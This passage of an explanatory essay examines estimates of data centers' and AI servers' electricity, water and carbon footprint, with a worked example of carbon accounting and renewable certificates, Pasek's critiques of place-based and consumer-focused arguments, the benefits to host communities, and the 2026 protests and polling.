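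Estimates of how hard the machines work are even less certain. Laboratory measurements suggest that an idle AI server draws about 20 percent of its maximum power, but some industry experts told the researchers that the figure could reach 50 percent in commercial use. The experts also thought that servers answering users' requests spend much less time working than the laboratory had assumed, so the researchers cut their assumption from 40 percent to a level that reaches 20 percent in 2030. No public data can settle either question. Setting both values at 30 percent adds 133 TWh to the 2030 forecast with no extra servers, and the full range is 521 to 843 TWh.

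Other estimates disagree by more than that. For 2020, *How much energy do data centers use* contrasts a worldwide estimate of 196 TWh from Masanet's group with one of 400 TWh from the researcher Ralph Hintemann, and considers both groups' models credible. If Hintemann is right, the growth started earlier. For 2030, the IEA's 2025 projection for the United States was about 430 TWh, a third below the Berkeley figure. The Berkeley figure is about two-thirds of the IEA's world total. The forecasters agree that consumption is rising quickly, but a town or utility needs a more precise estimate to decide how many power lines to build.

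AI's share is also a forecast. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55 percent of US data centers' electricity in 2030, and the share would be higher if it included the power for cooling them. By subtraction, storage and networking equipment together would use only about 8 percent. This counts against the argument about hoarding in Hogan's dumpster essay, at least for electricity, because storing old files takes little power compared with computing.

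Total water use is harder to estimate than electricity use. Smith and colleagues model only electricity, and they list water among the industry constraints that researchers need to understand better. A utility can meter the water entering a building, as Bluffdale did for the NSA, but a national total requires knowing how each site cools its servers. The total also depends on whether it includes the water that power stations use to generate the sites' electricity.

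### What a company's accounts leave out

To illustrate the published figures, suppose a data center's servers draw 100 megawatts all year. Over 8,760 hours, they use 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). If the whole building uses 1.2 times as much energy as the servers, the total is about 1,051 million kWh. If cooling evaporates 1.8 liters of water for each kWh the servers use, the site consumes about 1.6 billion liters a year. If the local grid emits 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kWh, the site's electricity use causes about 420,000 tonnes of CO2 emissions a year.

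These estimates depend on each assumption. If the grid ran entirely on coal, at around one kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the same building's electricity would produce more than a million tonnes. The building would use about 1.1 million gallons of water a day, but a design that recirculates its coolant could use a small fraction of that. The higher figure is about five times the NSA center's daily use in the August for which a figure is public.

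The owner can report the carbon in two ways. Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity by the average emissions of the local grid, which gives 420,000 tonnes. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the power the owner has paid for, and allows the owner to count renewable energy certificates. A producer receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it puts on a grid, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. If the owner buys about 1.05 million certificates, its market-based emissions are zero.

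That can be cheap. At invented prices of $3 per certificate and $60 per megawatt-hour, the certificates would cost about $3.2 million a year and the electricity $63 million, so the owner could report zero emissions from its electricity by adding 5 percent to its power bill.

Reported emissions of zero reflect a real cut if the company's purchase led to the building of a new wind farm. If the wind farm was already running and profitable, the purchase changed little except the accounts. Certificates counted over a whole year can also come from solar panels, which produce nothing at night, when the servers are still running. The location-based figure is a better guide to the burden on the grid, but it is an average, and the plant that starts up to meet new demand may be dirtier or cleaner than that average.

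Neither figure includes the emissions from making the servers or the water used to cool them. When a company publishes a single total for all its sites, readers also can't tell from it which sites are in dry valleys.

### Is the industry too small to matter?

Even after their recent growth, data centers cause a small share of the world's emissions. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. This implies roughly 175 million tonnes today, a fifth of the aviation figure that Masanet and Lei used. According to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), industry, household appliances and commercial buildings still contributed most to the growth in electricity demand in 2025. Demand from electric vehicles grew by 38 percent, so data centers weren't the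 fastest-growing consumers.

This is a good reply to anyone who presents data centers as a main cause of climate change, but a weaker one to complaints about particular places. In Smith and colleagues' forecast, data centers account for a third of all growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, and utilities build new power stations to meet growth. TechCentral.ie's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of US data centers' electricity in 2030, coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China, and renewable sources to supply about 70 percent in the European Union. Worldwide, emissions would rise by 70 percent while electricity use doubled, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by only about 15 percent.

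The companies can also argue that AI will save more energy than it uses, and the IEA's estimates give this some support. It estimates that well-documented uses, such as making industrial processes more efficient, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035, nearly four times what it expects data centers to use in 2030. But this assumes that "barriers to wider uptake are overcome", and the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 percent. The savings would equal about 3 percent of that demand, so the two effects might roughly cancel out. Gas saved by a small specialized program in a factory also does little to justify a data center that mostly generates videos.

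### Does a focus on place miss the point?

Pasek (2019), in *Managing Carbon and Data Flows*, raises a problem with media scholars' habit of starting with a single data center and its effects on its surroundings. She includes Hogan's Utah study in this tradition. Her own example is Boydton, Virginia, where Microsoft opened a data center in 2010 that needs more energy than the town does. To Microsoft, however, Boydton was one of more than 50 data centers in a network where one server can substitute for another.

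The company treats carbon in much the same way. In 2009 it promised to cut its emissions by 30 percent per unit of revenue, but its cloud business was growing too fast for that, so it turned to carbon credits, including some from a reserve in southern Chile that no employee seems to have visited. Pasek calls this "fungible mediation", which means turning local relationships into interchangeable units that companies can trade at a distance.

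A critic who proves that Boydton emits a lot of carbon may therefore be told that Microsoft has already dealt with it. Pasek concludes that better carbon numbers won't win the argument, and that critics should demand clean power on the grid that supplies each data center. She credits a long Greenpeace campaign with moving companies in this direction, and cites a 2018 agreement for more than 300 megawatts of solar power in Virginia. She therefore still defends a focus on place, but with more attention to how companies get around it. Hogan had already moved partly toward this approach in "Big data ecologies", which examines the companies' interests in forests as well as their buildings.

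Distance alone doesn't make a carbon purchase worthless, because the atmosphere is shared. Pasek's argument is much stronger about coal smoke, which harms people who live near the plant. Buying a certificate from another state doesn't remove that smoke.

### Would using less data help?

In a 2023 white paper, Pasek addressed another weakness in the critique, the idea that people can shrink the cloud's footprint by using it less. Much of the equipment that carries data has to stay on and draws the same power regardless of traffic. A carbon calculator divides that power among the users, so each user appears to control a share. Suppose a router draws 100 watts and serves 100 households. The calculator assigns one watt to each. If one household stops streaming, the router still draws 100 watts, and the calculator assigns slightly more to each of the other 99.

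This undermines advice to delete emails or give up Netflix, and so weakens any version of the critique that blames users. Demand can still do harm, because operators install enough equipment to meet peak use. If millions of households cut back permanently, companies would eventually buy fewer routers.

The argument also applies less neatly to AI servers, whose power changes a good deal with use. For example, a server might draw 2 kilowatts when idle and 8 when working. If it works 20 percent of the time, it averages 3.2 kilowatts. If it lost every user but stayed on, it would still draw 2, saving a little over a third of its energy. At 20 percent use, half of its energy is used while it is idle, which gives some support to Hogan's old complaint about machines that are always on.

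Pasek thinks local fights are a better use of people's effort than personal abstinence. Data centers can affect the water table, electricity prices, the risk of blackouts and nearby noise levels, and a town can bargain over all of these before it grants a permit.

### What host communities get, and the dispute of 2026

Supporters of data centers say the facilities bring investment, jobs and tax revenue. Virginia won the Boydton project with a package that included millions of dollars in grants, a sales tax exemption and a 90 percent cut in property taxes for 20 years. Pasek found that after construction ended, the workforce was small and Microsoft flew in specialists as needed instead of training residents. She doubts that the public investment has paid off, though she doesn't calculate the net return. A small town could still gain financially, since a tenth of the normal tax on a very expensive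 building may be more than the town ever collected on the empty land.

Data centers can raise or lower electricity prices. The IEA explains that where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices because the cost of the lines and power stations is spread over more sales. Where the utility has to build new capacity, prices may rise, and if the data center then fills up more slowly than its owner promised, other customers may have to pay for equipment that isn't needed yet. Regulators can prevent much of this by charging data centers for the upgrades they require.

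By late 2026, data centers had become a national political issue in several countries. Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) reports that several hundred activists occupied the Amsterdam site on November 6 as part of a two-day protest across Europe. In the US midterm elections that week, DCD's *NBC exit poll* reported that 56 percent of respondents called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also reported that 87 percent called them a factor of some kind, with Democrats much more heavily represented.

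There is no sign that Hogan's essay contributed to either event. The poll is evidence that voters care about data centers, but it doesn't show whether they were worried about electricity bills, water or AI itself. Voters can also call an issue a major factor and still vote for their usual party.
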